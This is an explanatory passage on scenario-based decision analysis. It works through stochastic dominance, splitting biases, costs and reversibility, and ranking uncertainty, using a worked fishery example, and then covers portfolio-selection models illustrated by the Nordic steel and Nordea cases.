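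Economists call this test first-order stochastic dominance. One set of probabilities dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of outcome, and a higher chance for at least one level. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, the idea appeared in some form as early as 1932, but researchers developed it and used it widely only from 1969–1970. *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (Hadar and Russell, 1969) is one of the papers from that period. Most of the early work concerned amounts such as income. *Stochastic dominance in an ordinal world* (Spector, Leshno and Ben Horin, 1996) develops rules for outcomes that can only be ranked, as is usually the case with scenarios, and shows that these rules are consistent with expected utility.

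*Loss Aversion and State-Dependent Linear Utility Functions for Monetary Returns* (2024) rewrites expected utility in steps, as above, and proves that one option dominates another if and only if it has the higher expected utility for every set of values in the given order. A weaker test therefore could not guarantee higher expected utility for all of those sets of values.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) goes further and proposes treating first-order dominance as a sufficient criterion of rational choice under uncertainty. It argues that dominance is weaker and less controversial than the usual axioms of decision theory but can still support strong practical conclusions. In the fishery, dominance alone lets the planners reject doing nothing, since monitoring is better, but it doesn't let them rank the three actions. To compare two actions, they subtract one row from the other and run the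 same test. Monitoring minus the trade threat gives −2, +8, −2 and −4, which fails at the first total, and the threat minus monitoring fails at the second. The other pairs also fail in both directions.

An action can also pass the test even if its effect is small. An action that moves a hundredth of a percentage point from S4 to S1 passes, while one that moves 20 points from S4 to S2 and 1 point from S1 to S2 fails.

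Some planners won't agree on the order. One might prefer a recovered stock without a treaty (S2), and another a treaty with a declining stock (S3), because a treaty could help the stock later. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) requires a complete order for its equivalence between running totals and preference under all values, so the planners can run the test once for each order that someone defends. With S3 in second place, monitoring's totals are +4, +2 and +2, so it still passes and the disagreement doesn't change the result.

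If the test doesn't settle a choice, the planners can add an assumption about the values. Suppose they agree that avoiding the worst matters most, so the step from S4 to S3 is worth at least as much as the step from S3 to S2, which is worth at least as much as the step from S2 to S1. They then add up the running totals, starting from S4. The catch cut gives +4, then 4 + 6 = 10, then 10 − 6 = 4. None of these is negative, so the catch cut now improves on doing nothing. The trade threat still fails, because its lowest total is −2. Economists get second-order dominance from a similar assumption about money, that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

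Neither set of values in the opening table satisfies the extra assumption, because both make the step from S3 to S2 larger than the step from S4 to S3. *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws* (Mao, Wang and Zhao, 2026) discusses newer rules that fall between the standard degrees of dominance. Each rule adds a different condition on preferences, and the same person can meet several of them, so it is hard to say which rule to use. Planners choosing between such rules would probably do better to ask the decision maker for rough values.

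### Why counting pluses fails

Counting the pluses and minuses in a table doesn't show which action is best, because a plus under a bad scenario means the action makes that scenario more likely. The trade threat has two pluses and the other actions have one each, but one of the threat's pluses is under S4, the worst scenario.

A more careful reader could count a rise in a good scenario or a fall in a bad one as favourable, and subtract the unfavourable changes. If S1 and S2 are good and S3 and S4 are bad, joint monitoring scores 3, the catch cut scores 2 and the trade threat scores −1. But these scores depend on how the planners divide the scenarios. Suppose they split S2 into three versions, one for each party that could win the next election, and the election is unrelated to fishing. The catch cut's 12-point rise becomes three rises of 4 points, each of which counts as favourable. Its score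 goes from 2 to 4 and it overtakes monitoring, although nobody has learned anything new about the actions.

Splitting S2 into three versions doesn't change the expected gain, because each version is still worth 60 and 3 × 0.04 × 60 equals 0.12 × 60. A split should change an action's expected gain only if it separates outcomes that the planners value differently, as when they divided S1 into lasting and fragile agreements.

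People's judgements are less stable than the arithmetic. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* shows that people assigning probabilities to a list of events are biased toward equal shares. The suggested reason is that they start there and adjust too little. With four columns, equal shares give S2 a probability of 25%. Splitting S2 into three makes six columns, and equal shares then give its three versions a combined 50%.

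This bias can distort the comparison with doing nothing more than it distorts the order of the actions. Suppose the planners take the baseline from data, and a rater's figures for every action are shifted a tenth of the way from their true values toward 25% in each of the original four columns. Monitoring's expected gain then appears to be 1.5 instead of 3.6. The catch cut and the trade threat appear to be about −1.0 and −0.6, so both seem harmful. The order of the actions is still correct, because the bias shrinks every true gain by a tenth and then subtracts the same 1.7. Having the same rater estimate the baseline and the actions in the same columns cancels most of the bias.

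Splitting may also distort values. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied how the weight people give an objective changes when analysts divide it into more detailed ones. Early experiments suggested that the parts together receive more weight than the whole did. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes the same explanation as for probabilities, that people start from equal shares and adjust too little, and offers a model for correcting the weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that these results are averages over large groups and don't show what any individual does.

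Asking people to spread 100 points of importance across the columns of an effect table can inflate the weight of a scenario that is split into versions. Someone may give S2 30 points as a single column, but give its three versions 15 points each, for a total of 45. It is better to ask how good each scenario would be if it happened, since the answer for one version of S2 doesn't depend on how many other versions there are.

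### Costs and benefits outside the table

A ranking by expected gain leaves out the resources each action needs. In their steel case study, Vilkkumaa and colleagues assumed that every action would use roughly the same resources, because the proposals were short descriptions rather than detailed plans. This assumption may be acceptable in an early workshop, but a trade threat and a monitoring system are unlikely to need the same resources.

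To include costs, the planners must convert the value scale into money. Suppose the 100-point difference between S4 and S1 is worth $1 billion to the country. Each point of expected gain is then worth $10 million, so monitoring is worth $36 million and the trade threat $12 million. If monitoring costs $30 million and the threat $2 million, their net gains are $6 million and $10 million, so the threat moves ahead of monitoring.

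The planners also need to add each action's direct benefits and harms within the scenarios, which come from the performance table. Let wᵢ be the value of scenario i when the country has taken the action, and vᵢ its value otherwise. The total gain is then:

(q₁ − p₁)v₁ + … + (qₙ − pₙ)vₙ + q₁(w₁ − v₁) + … + qₙ(wₙ − vₙ)

The first half is the expected gain from the effect table. The second half is the average direct benefit, calculated with the probabilities that apply if the country acts, because nobody receives the benefit otherwise. Suppose the catch cut harms fishing communities by the equivalent of 2 units in every scenario. Its total gain falls from 0.8 to −1.2, so the country would do better to carry on as before. Suppose also that the records from monitoring are worth 3 units in S3, but the paperwork causes a loss of 1 unit in each of the other scenarios. The direct effects come to 0.18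 × 3 − 0.82 × 1 = −0.28, and monitoring's total gain falls only slightly, to 3.32.

The running-total test covers only the first half of the formula. Monitoring passes the test, but a monitoring system that cost more than 4 units in every scenario would be a mistake under any values that keep the agreed order.

Reversibility matters when the planners expect to learn something after they act. Suppose the trade threat's expected gain of 1.2 is the average of two equally likely cases: a gain of 8 if the neighbour responds well and a loss of 5.6 if it responds badly. If the country could see the response and withdraw the threat without lasting harm, it would keep the gain and avoid the loss, for an average of 4, which is more than monitoring's 3.6. Threats are hard to take back, so the threat's value is probably closer to 1.2 than to 4. But a catch cut that the government can end after one season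 should be rated somewhat above its expected gain.

The managers in the steel case were reluctant to make large, irreversible investments whose benefits depended heavily on how the future turned out. When the model's results did not clearly favor or rule out an action, they planned a small first investment that they could expand or abandon later.

### Adoption

Someone who can simply carry out an action gets the whole of its row. Someone who can only argue for it gets a share, equal to the change they make in the chance of adoption. Suppose a conservation charity campaigns for the catch cut and raises the chance that the government adopts it from 20% to 30%. The campaign changes the government's decision in a net 10 of 100 possible futures, so it earns a tenth of row B:

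| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, if adopted | −6 | +12 | −2 | −4 | +0.8 |
| Campaign for B | −0.6 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.08 |

Multiplying the row by 30% would overstate the campaign's effect, because the government might have cut the catch without it. Even a campaign for an excellent policy gets a rating of zero if the policy is certain to pass anyway.

The best action to carry out may not be the best one to campaign for. Monitoring has 4.5 times the expected gain of the catch cut. But if a campaign could raise the chance that the government starts monitoring only from 60% to 62%, the campaign's expected gain is a fiftieth of the gain in row A, or 0.07. That makes it about as valuable as the campaign for the catch cut. If S2 were worth 90, the campaign for the catch cut would have an expected gain of 0.44 and be far better.

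This calculation assumes that a campaign changes only the chance of adoption. But a failed campaign could turn the fishing industry against all regulation, and a successful one could use up political attention that another proposal needed (such interactions are considered when choosing several actions together). The estimated change in the chance of adoption is also a guess, often a worse one than the figures in the row. If a charity isn't sure whether its campaign would add 10 percentage points or 1, its estimate of the result is uncertain by a factor of ten.

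### How firm the order is

A ranking can look more certain than the figures behind it. The usual remedy is to give a range for each cell, but the planners have to vary the cells in a row together so that they still sum to zero.

The catch cut moves 6 points from S1 to S2, because it makes an agreement less likely, and 6 points from the two scenarios of decline to S2. If the planners are sure about the second shift but think the first could be anywhere between 2 and 10 points, the expected gain lies between −0.8 and 2.4, with S2 worth 60. Someone who treated the cells separately would get −5.6 by combining the worst figures for S1 and S2, and 7.2 by combining the best. Neither combination is possible, because the changes in a row must sum to zero and these don't.

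The planners could do the same for the other actions. If the trade threat adds between 0 and 4 points to S4, all taken from S2, its gain lies between 0 and 2.4. If monitoring could have anything from half to one and a half times its estimated effects, its gain lies between 1.8 and 5.4. A program can then draw a figure at random from each range, rank the actions, and repeat this thousands of times. If every figure in a range is equally likely and the ranges are independent, the results are:

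| Comparison | How often the first action is ahead |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and the catch cut | 98% |
| Monitoring and the trade threat | 98% |
| The trade threat and the catch cut | 62% |

The planners can reasonably say that monitoring comes first and that the trade threat and the catch cut are tied. Ranks of 1, 2 and 3 would suggest that the trade threat is better than the catch cut, but their order reverses in more than a third of the draws.

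The 98% figures assume that S2 is worth 60. If the planners keep the central estimate of every effect but let the value of S2 vary between 50 and 95, the catch cut comes first in about 26% of draws. More research on fish would do little to help the planners choose between monitoring and the catch cut, but talking to the minister about the treaty might.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because all three rows may rest on the same view of how the neighbour will behave. An error in that view could move them together or in opposite directions. If several people have rated the whole table, it is simpler and probably safer to calculate each person's ranking and report how many people ranked one action above another. This keeps each rater's assumptions together, though it misses any error that all the raters share.

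The planners should decide in advance what counts as a tie, such as any pair in which neither action is ahead in at least 90% of draws. Action A could tie with B, and B with C, while A is clearly ahead of C. Sorting these into tiers would separate two actions that the planners can't tell apart, so a list of pairwise comparisons is more accurate when there are only a few actions.

The action at the top of a long list is also likely to be there partly by luck. Suppose 20 proposals all have a true gain of 1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.9 on average. The top action will probably achieve less than its estimate, so it makes sense to have a second group of raters look at the top few before anyone commits money.

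### Whether to publish a ranking

Planners have a good practical reason to publish a ranking. Officials with 20 proposals and one afternoon will rank them somehow, and if they only have the table, they may just count the pluses. A published ranking can at least use a defensible criterion. If the planners state the value they gave each scenario, a critic can argue that S2 should have a value of 90 and show how that would affect the ranking, which isn't possible with an official's unexplained preference.

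Those who would publish only the table can reply that planners shouldn't choose the values behind a ranking. How much a treaty matters compared with a healthy fish stock is a political question, and knowing about fish or diplomacy gives raters no special authority to answer it. A ranking also goes out of date when the government changes, even if the effects haven't. Costs and chances of adoption differ from reader to reader, so a ranking made for a ministry could mislead a charity. People also remember ranks more easily than the conditions attached to them.

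The second case seems stronger when the planners don't know who will use the table, and the first seems stronger when they work for a particular decision maker who has supplied the values. In the steel case, the managers were the decision makers, and they appreciated getting several recommended sets of actions instead of a single best one.

When publishing the table for a wider audience, the planners can state the conditions under which each action ranks first. For the fishery, they could write: "Before costs, joint monitoring is better than carrying on as before for anyone who prefers S1 to S2, S2 to S3 and S3 to S4. If S1, S3 and S4 are valued at 100, 20 and 0, joint monitoring has the largest expected gain when S2 is valued between 30 and 83. The trade threat ranks first when S2 is valued below 30, and the catch cut ranks first when it is valued above 83."

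## Choosing several actions together

An action can achieve more or less once a country has taken another, so the two highest-ranked actions may not be the best pair. In the fishery table, joint monitoring ranks first with an expected gain of 3.6 and the trade threat ranks second with 1.2, but each figure compares one action alone with carrying on as before.

The effects of different actions often overlap. Patrol boats and joint monitoring both stop crews from landing more fish than they declare, so a country that has one gains less from adding the other. Experts in the nuclear study expected six policies together to cut the risk by 50%, far less than the sum of the separate cuts. Actions can also reinforce each other. A neighbour may not believe that a country has cut its catch, but shared landing records would prove it, and the neighbour might then cut its own. One action can also cancel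 another, for example if a trade threat leads the neighbour to leave the monitoring scheme.

Suppose patrol boats alone would gain 3, which ranks them second, while the catch cut stays last with 0.8. If monitoring and patrol boats mostly stop the same cheating, together they might gain only 4. If monitoring and the catch cut reinforce each other, that pair might gain 7.6. The best pair would then be the first and last actions in the ranking.

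Costs can change which actions are best to choose, even when the actions don't interact. With $30 million to spend, a country could buy monitoring for a gain of 3.6, or two $15 million actions that gain 2 each, for a total of 4.

### Adding points and multiplying ratios

Planners who have rated only single actions need a rule for combining the actions' rows. The table shows two rules applied to joint monitoring (A) and the catch cut (B), with the scenarios valued at 100, 60, 20 and 0 as before. The last row is a hypothetical direct rating of the pair by someone who expects the actions to reinforce each other.

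| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 44% | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3.6 |
| B alone | 34% | 42% | 18% | 6% | 0.8 |
| Both, adding points | 38% | 42% | 16% | 4% | 4.4 |
| Both, multiplying ratios | 37.3% | 41.8% | 16.1% | 4.8% | 3.6 |
| Both, rated directly | 44% | 38% | 14% | 4% | 7.6 |

Adding the points assumes that each action changes a scenario's probability by the same number of percentage points whether or not the country takes the other action. For S1, adding gives 40 + 4 − 6 = 38.

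Multiplying the ratios gives 40% × 1.1 × 0.85 = 37.4% for S1. The four products sum to 100.4%, so the planners divide each by 1.004 to get about 37%, 42%, 16% and 5%. This rule assumes that each action changes the odds between any two scenarios by the same factor whether or not the country also takes the other action. For example, monitoring alone raises the probability of S1 from 4 to 5.5 times that of S4, a factor of 1.375, and the rule applies the same factor when the country also cuts its catch.

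The two results differ by less than 1 point in every cell, but they lead to different advice. If the country has already chosen monitoring, the catch cut adds 0.8 points under the first rule and almost nothing under the second.

Adding the effects of actions can also produce impossible probabilities. Monitoring and the catch cut together lower the probability of S4 from 10% to 4%, so adding a third action that would lower it by 5 points on its own gives −1%. Multiplying never gives a negative probability, but it can still overstate the combined effect. Ten actions that each multiply the probability of S4 by 0.8 would reduce it from 10% to about 1% before rescaling, even if half of the original 10% came from damage that no catch policy can repair.

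Neither rule accounts for why the actions work. For example, if shared records let the country make its catch cut conditional on the neighbour's, the neighbour could no longer benefit without making its own cut. The country's cut might then stop lowering S1, as in the last row. Planners should rate a pair directly when they can name a reason for an interaction, and use a rule only for other pairs.

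Rating every possible set of actions becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. Three actions make 8 sets, including the empty one, but 20 make 1,048,576. Engineers who plan electricity networks have the same problem, because a grid's reliability depends on everything they build. *Choosing Portfolios of Reinforcement Actions for Distribution Grids Based on Partial Information* therefore evaluates whole portfolios (sets of actions) instead of one reinforcement at a time.

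### The 2018 portfolio model

An earlier model by Liesiö and Salo (2012) compared investment portfolios across scenarios without exact probabilities, but it treated uncertainties, such as changes in the wider economy, as external. The model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues also lets the portfolio affect the probabilities.

The analysts begin with a performance table. A portfolio's total score in scenario i, written xᵢ, is the sum of its actions' scores there. A utility function uᵢ converts the total into how much the decision maker values it, for example if each extra unit matters less than the one before. The portfolio's expected utility is then:

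EU = p₁u₁(x₁) + … + pₙuₙ(xₙ)

Some actions are worth more or less together than the sum of their scores. To account for this, the analysts add an imaginary action whose score is the bonus or penalty. A computer includes it only when the portfolio contains enough of the real actions concerned. The analysts can also set a budget, or allow one action only if the portfolio contains another.

The next step is to group the portfolios that have the same influence on the scenario probabilities. In an example by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, action 1 affects the probabilities by itself, actions 2 and 3 affect them only together, and no other action affects them. This makes four groups, however many other actions there are. The experts estimate one row of probabilities for each group, so they have four rows to estimate instead of one for every portfolio.

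The experts don't have to give exact figures. In the same example, they say that scenario 2 is always at least as probable as scenario 3, and add further limits for some of the groups:

| Portfolios that contain | Further limits on the probabilities |
|---|---|
| Neither action 1 nor both 2 and 3 | None |
| Action 1, but not both 2 and 3 | Scenario 1 is at least as probable as 2 and 3 combined |
| Actions 2 and 3, but not 1 | Scenario 1 is at least 50%, and scenario 3 at most 10% |
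| All three | All of the above |

With three scenarios, "at least as probable as the other two combined" means the same as "at least 50%". The last two groups therefore have identical limits, and adding action 1 to actions 2 and 3 does not change the model's assumptions about the future.

One portfolio dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under all the probabilities within the limits, and higher under some of them. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so a computer needs to check only the corners of the permitted region. For example, if the only limit is that each of three scenarios has a probability of at least 10%, the corners are the three cases in which one scenario has 80% and the others have 10% each. The model's recommended choices are the non-dominated portfolios, meaning those that no other portfolio dominates.

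Two portfolios in the same group always face the same probabilities. In another example in the paper, one portfolio's expected utility ranges from 0.50 to 0.75, and a second portfolio in its group is always 0.15 lower, so the first is always better even though their ranges overlap. A portfolio is certain to be at least as good as one in a different group only if its worst case is at least as good as the other's best case, because their probabilities can vary independently in the model.

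The model accepts limits on each row but not on the difference between two rows, which is a serious drawback for anyone who starts from an effect table. Suppose the fishery planners think S1's baseline could be anywhere between 30% and 50%, but are sure that monitoring moves 4 points from S4 to S1. They would have to enter 30–50% without monitoring and 34–54% with it. The model could then compare 34% with monitoring to 50% without, and so retain "do nothing" as a reasonable option. This is the same error as subtracting the overall ranges in the bay example. Planners who trust their estimated changes more than their baselines should change both rows together when they compare portfolios.

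The model also has the company choose all its actions at once. *Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira, 2019) presents a method for decisions made in several stages, where earlier choices can change the probabilities of later events. It would suit a country that wants to start monitoring and see how the neighbour reacts before deciding whether to make a trade threat.

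### Core, borderline and exterior actions

A list of non-dominated portfolios can be long, so the model also sorts individual actions into three groups. Core actions appear in every non-dominated portfolio, borderline actions appear in some but not all, and exterior actions appear in none. If the only non-dominated portfolios for the fishery were A with B and A with C, then A (monitoring) would be core, and B and C would be borderline.

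A small example in slides from IIASA, an international institute for systems analysis, shows how much this can narrow a decision. A company can run a marketing campaign, which makes the probability of high demand at least 60% instead of at most 50%. Of 373 possible portfolios, only two are non-dominated. Both contain the same five core actions, but only one portfolio includes the campaign. The company can therefore commit to the five core actions and discuss only what else to buy. With a budget of $59 million, accounting for how actions change the probabilities raised the worst-case expected value by 39% and the best-case expected value by 47%. These gains depend on the campaign working as well as the example assumes.

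The three categories have an advantage over a ranked list when information is incomplete. New statements about probabilities can turn borderline actions into core or exterior ones, but core and exterior actions keep their category unless the new information lies exactly on the edge of the old limits. Vilkkumaa and colleagues therefore advise starting with loose statements and tightening them only if the recommendations aren't clear enough. The guarantee covers only new information within the earlier limits, so a core action could lose its place if an expert had set a limit wrongly or someone later corrected an action's score.

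An action's core index is the share of non-dominated portfolios that contain it. Planners should choose a complete portfolio from the list instead of picking borderline actions separately, because ranking actions by this index would bring back the original problem. Suppose two equally good firms offer to build the catch database. Half of the non-dominated portfolios might contain one firm's bid and half the other's. Each bid would then have an index of 0.5 and look optional, even though every non-dominated portfolio includes one of them.

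### What the steel companies were advised to do

The Nordic steel companies built their scenarios from uncertainties about technology, globalisation, the internet, politics and consumer values. In "Internet havens", conflict and information warfare disrupt the internet, and platforms become closed networks for particular sectors. In "Fast transition", European documentation rules become the world standard and give European steelmakers an advantage over cheap Chinese steel. In "Stuck in tar", violent conflicts shift technology investment towards the military, and small companies have to form coalitions.

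The participants disagreed about which scenario was most probable, so the analysts required only that each have a probability of at least 10%. They then added the statements that the participants could agree on about the seven actions with an influence on the scenarios, which Vilkkumaa and colleagues list in slides from 2017:

| If the portfolio includes | Agreed statement |
|---|---|
| Traceability requirements, sustainability requirements or information security | "Internet havens" and "Fast transition" are each at least as probable as "Stuck in tar" |
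| Sector-focused development or EU steel legislation | "Fast transition" is at least as probable as "Stuck in tar" |
| Open interfaces | "Fast transition" is at least as probable as either of the others |
| Partnering | "Fast transition" is at least twice as probable as "Stuck in tar", and "Internet havens" at least as probable |

Seven actions make 128 combinations, but the statements produced only seven different sets of limits. This made the questions manageable for a group of managers, but it left out much of what an effect table contains, because no statement specifies how probable a scenario would be without the action. If the companies took none of the seven actions, "Stuck in tar" could have any probability from 10% to 80%. Work on EU steel legislation lowers the maximum to 45%, and partnering lowers it to 25%. Someone who already thought "Fast transition" was twice as probable as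 "Stuck in tar" could agree with the statement about partnering without believing that partnering changes anything.

The companies looked most closely at portfolios of up to eight of the 23 actions. Of the 880,970 such portfolios, 26 were non-dominated. Platform investment and EU steel legislation were core actions. The 26 portfolios drew on only 11 actions, so at least 12 of the 23 were exterior, and the companies could stop discussing them.

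To pick one of the 26, the analysts used two cautious rules. One looks for the highest expected value in the worst case, and the other for the smallest possible regret. Both chose the same portfolio:

- **Good in all three scenarios:** platform investment, EU steel legislation, information security and new sources of income
- **Very good in "Internet havens":** open interfaces and traceability requirements
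- **Very good in "Fast transition":** speed and agility
- **Very good in "Stuck in tar":** partnering

The recommended portfolio of eight actions includes partnering and traceability requirements but leaves out service business and certification, which have higher core indices because they appeared in more of the 26 portfolios. The two omitted actions do best in "Fast transition", which speed and agility already covers, so the cautious rules probably favoured actions that protect the companies in the other two scenarios.

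Including the actions' influence on scenario probabilities changed the results for more than sector-focused development. Partnering was a core action in portfolios of 7 to 15 actions when the analysts ignored this influence, but became borderline when they included it. Partnering is most useful in the "Stuck in tar" scenario, and both partnering and the other recommended actions make that scenario less of a concern. By contrast, including the influence made service business, certification, and speed and agility core actions in portfolios of 10 to 15 actions.

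The comparison shows that the extra judgements changed the advice, but not that they improved it. Under the agreed limits, "Fast transition" has a probability of 40% to 80% with the recommended portfolio and 10% to 80% with none of the seven actions, so the portfolio could help a great deal or have no effect. The analysts did test their assumption that every extra unit of performance is equally valuable. Switching to a utility function that gives less weight to each further unit made hardly any difference.

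### The Nordea case

In the steel study, the experts could be vague about probabilities but had to score every action exactly. *A framework for selecting action portfolios with incomplete and action-dependent scenario probabilities* (Vilkkumaa, Rikkinen and Liesiö, 2025) lets experts leave an action's performance in each scenario partly open and allows for several objectives without exact weights. For example, a bank could specify that an action would earn between €5 million and €20 million in one scenario, and that profit matters at least as much as customer satisfaction. Expected value becomes harder to calculate because uncertain probabilities are now multiplied by uncertain scores.

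The more the experts leave open, the more portfolios tend to remain non-dominated. A long list is more honest than a short one based on invented precision, but eventually it becomes too long to help anyone choose. The framework's reference list includes Lewis's paper on causal decision theory, which suggests that the framework's developers had considered the difference between an action's effect and a conditional forecast.

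Vilkkumaa, Rikkinen and Liesiö used the framework to support strategy work in the payments unit of Nordea, the largest retail bank in the Nordic countries. The process produced recommendations about which actions to take. The researchers later interviewed the participants and identified three kinds of impact. The unit carried out recommendations and strengthened the capabilities needed to do so. It also gained information that helped it judge the recommendations as events unfolded. Finally, participants reported a higher level of strategic discussion.

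Interviews are a good way to find out whether an organisation used the advice, which part of the process people remembered, and what they did differently afterwards. But the bank had no similar unit that planned without the framework, so the interviews can't show whether the framework improved its decisions. Strategic discussion might have improved just as much if the same people had spent the same time on an ordinary scenario exercise. Participants who had put work into the process may also have remembered it favourably, or given it credit for actions they were already planning.

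In a stronger test, researchers would give several comparable business units the same scenarios and the same amount of time, but ask only some of them to judge how actions affect the scenarios' probabilities. The researchers could then compare the units' choices and, after some years, their results. A bank probably has too few similar units to measure the effect on profits clearly, but even a few would show whether the extra questions change managers' decisions.

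### Comparing performance without probabilities

Liesiö, who helped develop both frameworks, also worked on an approach that requires no probabilities. *Supporting Scenario‐Based Decision‐Making With Multi‐Objective Optimization* (Korhonen, Liesiö and colleagues, 2025) treats performance in each scenario as a separate objective. A portfolio is Pareto optimal if no other portfolio does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. The decision maker explores the Pareto optimal portfolios with interactive software and decides, for example, how much performance in a good scenario to give up for better protection in a bad one.

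Korhonen and colleagues show that Pareto optimality works for two schools that disagree about what scenario weights mean. One school treats scenarios as mutually exclusive futures with probabilities, while the other treats them as criteria whose weights reflect a mixture of how likely and how important each scenario is. A decision maker can therefore discard portfolios that are not Pareto optimal without settling the dispute or estimating probabilities, which is difficult.

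But the approach doesn't use everything people know. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (2022) gives an invented example in which someone compares algorithms under five scenarios and can rank the scenarios by probability, but can't say how probable each one is. Using the ranking let them rule out more algorithms than Pareto analysis alone.

A more serious problem arises when actions influence which scenario comes about. In Jeffrey's disarmament example, a Pareto analysis discards arming, even for someone who is confident that arming would prevent a war. Similarly, suppose monitoring the fishery costs the equivalent of 1 unit in every scenario and brings no direct benefit. A Pareto analysis then discards it because it does worse than carrying on as before in all four scenarios. But its influence on the probabilities is worth 3.6, so the country would gain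 2.6 overall.

The approach is therefore most likely to reject actions meant only to make a better future more probable, such as treaties, lobbying and prevention.

Planners can still use both approaches together. In the 2018 model, all the portfolios in a group face the same probabilities, so planners can safely discard any portfolio that does worse than another in its group in every scenario. The algorithm by Vilkkumaa and colleagues starts with this step and only then uses the probability limits. In the fishery, planners could compare different monitoring systems without probabilities if the systems affect the neighbour and the fish in the same way. They would need an effect table to decide whether to monitor at all.

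### How other actors respond

The coin-toss question lets later events change, so a careful rater already allows for the neighbour's reaction to a single action. The neighbour can react differently to a set of actions. In an earlier example, the trade threat was equally likely to gain 8, if the neighbour responds well, or lose 5.6, if it responds badly. Suppose a neighbour that responds badly also leaves the monitoring scheme. Monitoring and the threat together then gain 8 + 3.6 = 11.6 in the good case and lose 5.6 in the bad one, for an average gain of 3. This is less than the 4.8 found by adding their separate gains, and less than the 3.6 from monitoring alone.

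Other actors may also be making plans of their own. Suppose two manufacturers each want their smartphone operating system to become the industry standard, which would be worth $1 billion to the winner. Each has a 50% chance. An investment of $150 million would raise a company's chance by 20 points if its rival doesn't invest, but the two investments cancel out if both do. The expected profits, in millions of dollars, are:

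| | Second company waits | Second company invests |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 500 for each | 300 for the first, 700 − 150 = 550 for the second |
| First company invests | 700 − 150 = 550 for the first, 300 for the second | 500 − 150 = 350 for each |

Investing earns each company $50 million more than waiting, whatever the other does. Both will therefore invest, and each will end up $150 million worse off than if neither had. An effect table that recorded +20 points for the investment would be correct if the other company's choice stayed fixed, but the probabilities would not change when both invest.

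Something similar may happen in the business that Nordea was planning for. *A study of turbulence in the Swedish payment system*, which draws on interviews, workshops and earlier literature, argues that firms' seemingly rational competitive actions may make their market more turbulent. A model that helps one bank choose its actions would leave out this effect if it held the other banks' behavior constant.

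Vilkkumaa and colleagues leave the problem to future work. They suggest combining their model with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, because key uncertainties in corporate strategy often concern competitors.

Until then, planners can treat an important response as an intermediate event and estimate the portfolio's effect with and without it. This works well for fishing crews or consumers, whose reaction may be uncertain but who aren't trying to outguess the planners. For a rival government or company, it is better to make a table of both sides' choices, like the one for the two manufacturers, and look for a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. If two countries have three possible actions each, each country can choose from 8 portfolios, which makes 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, so the planners should include only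 the responses that could reverse their decision.
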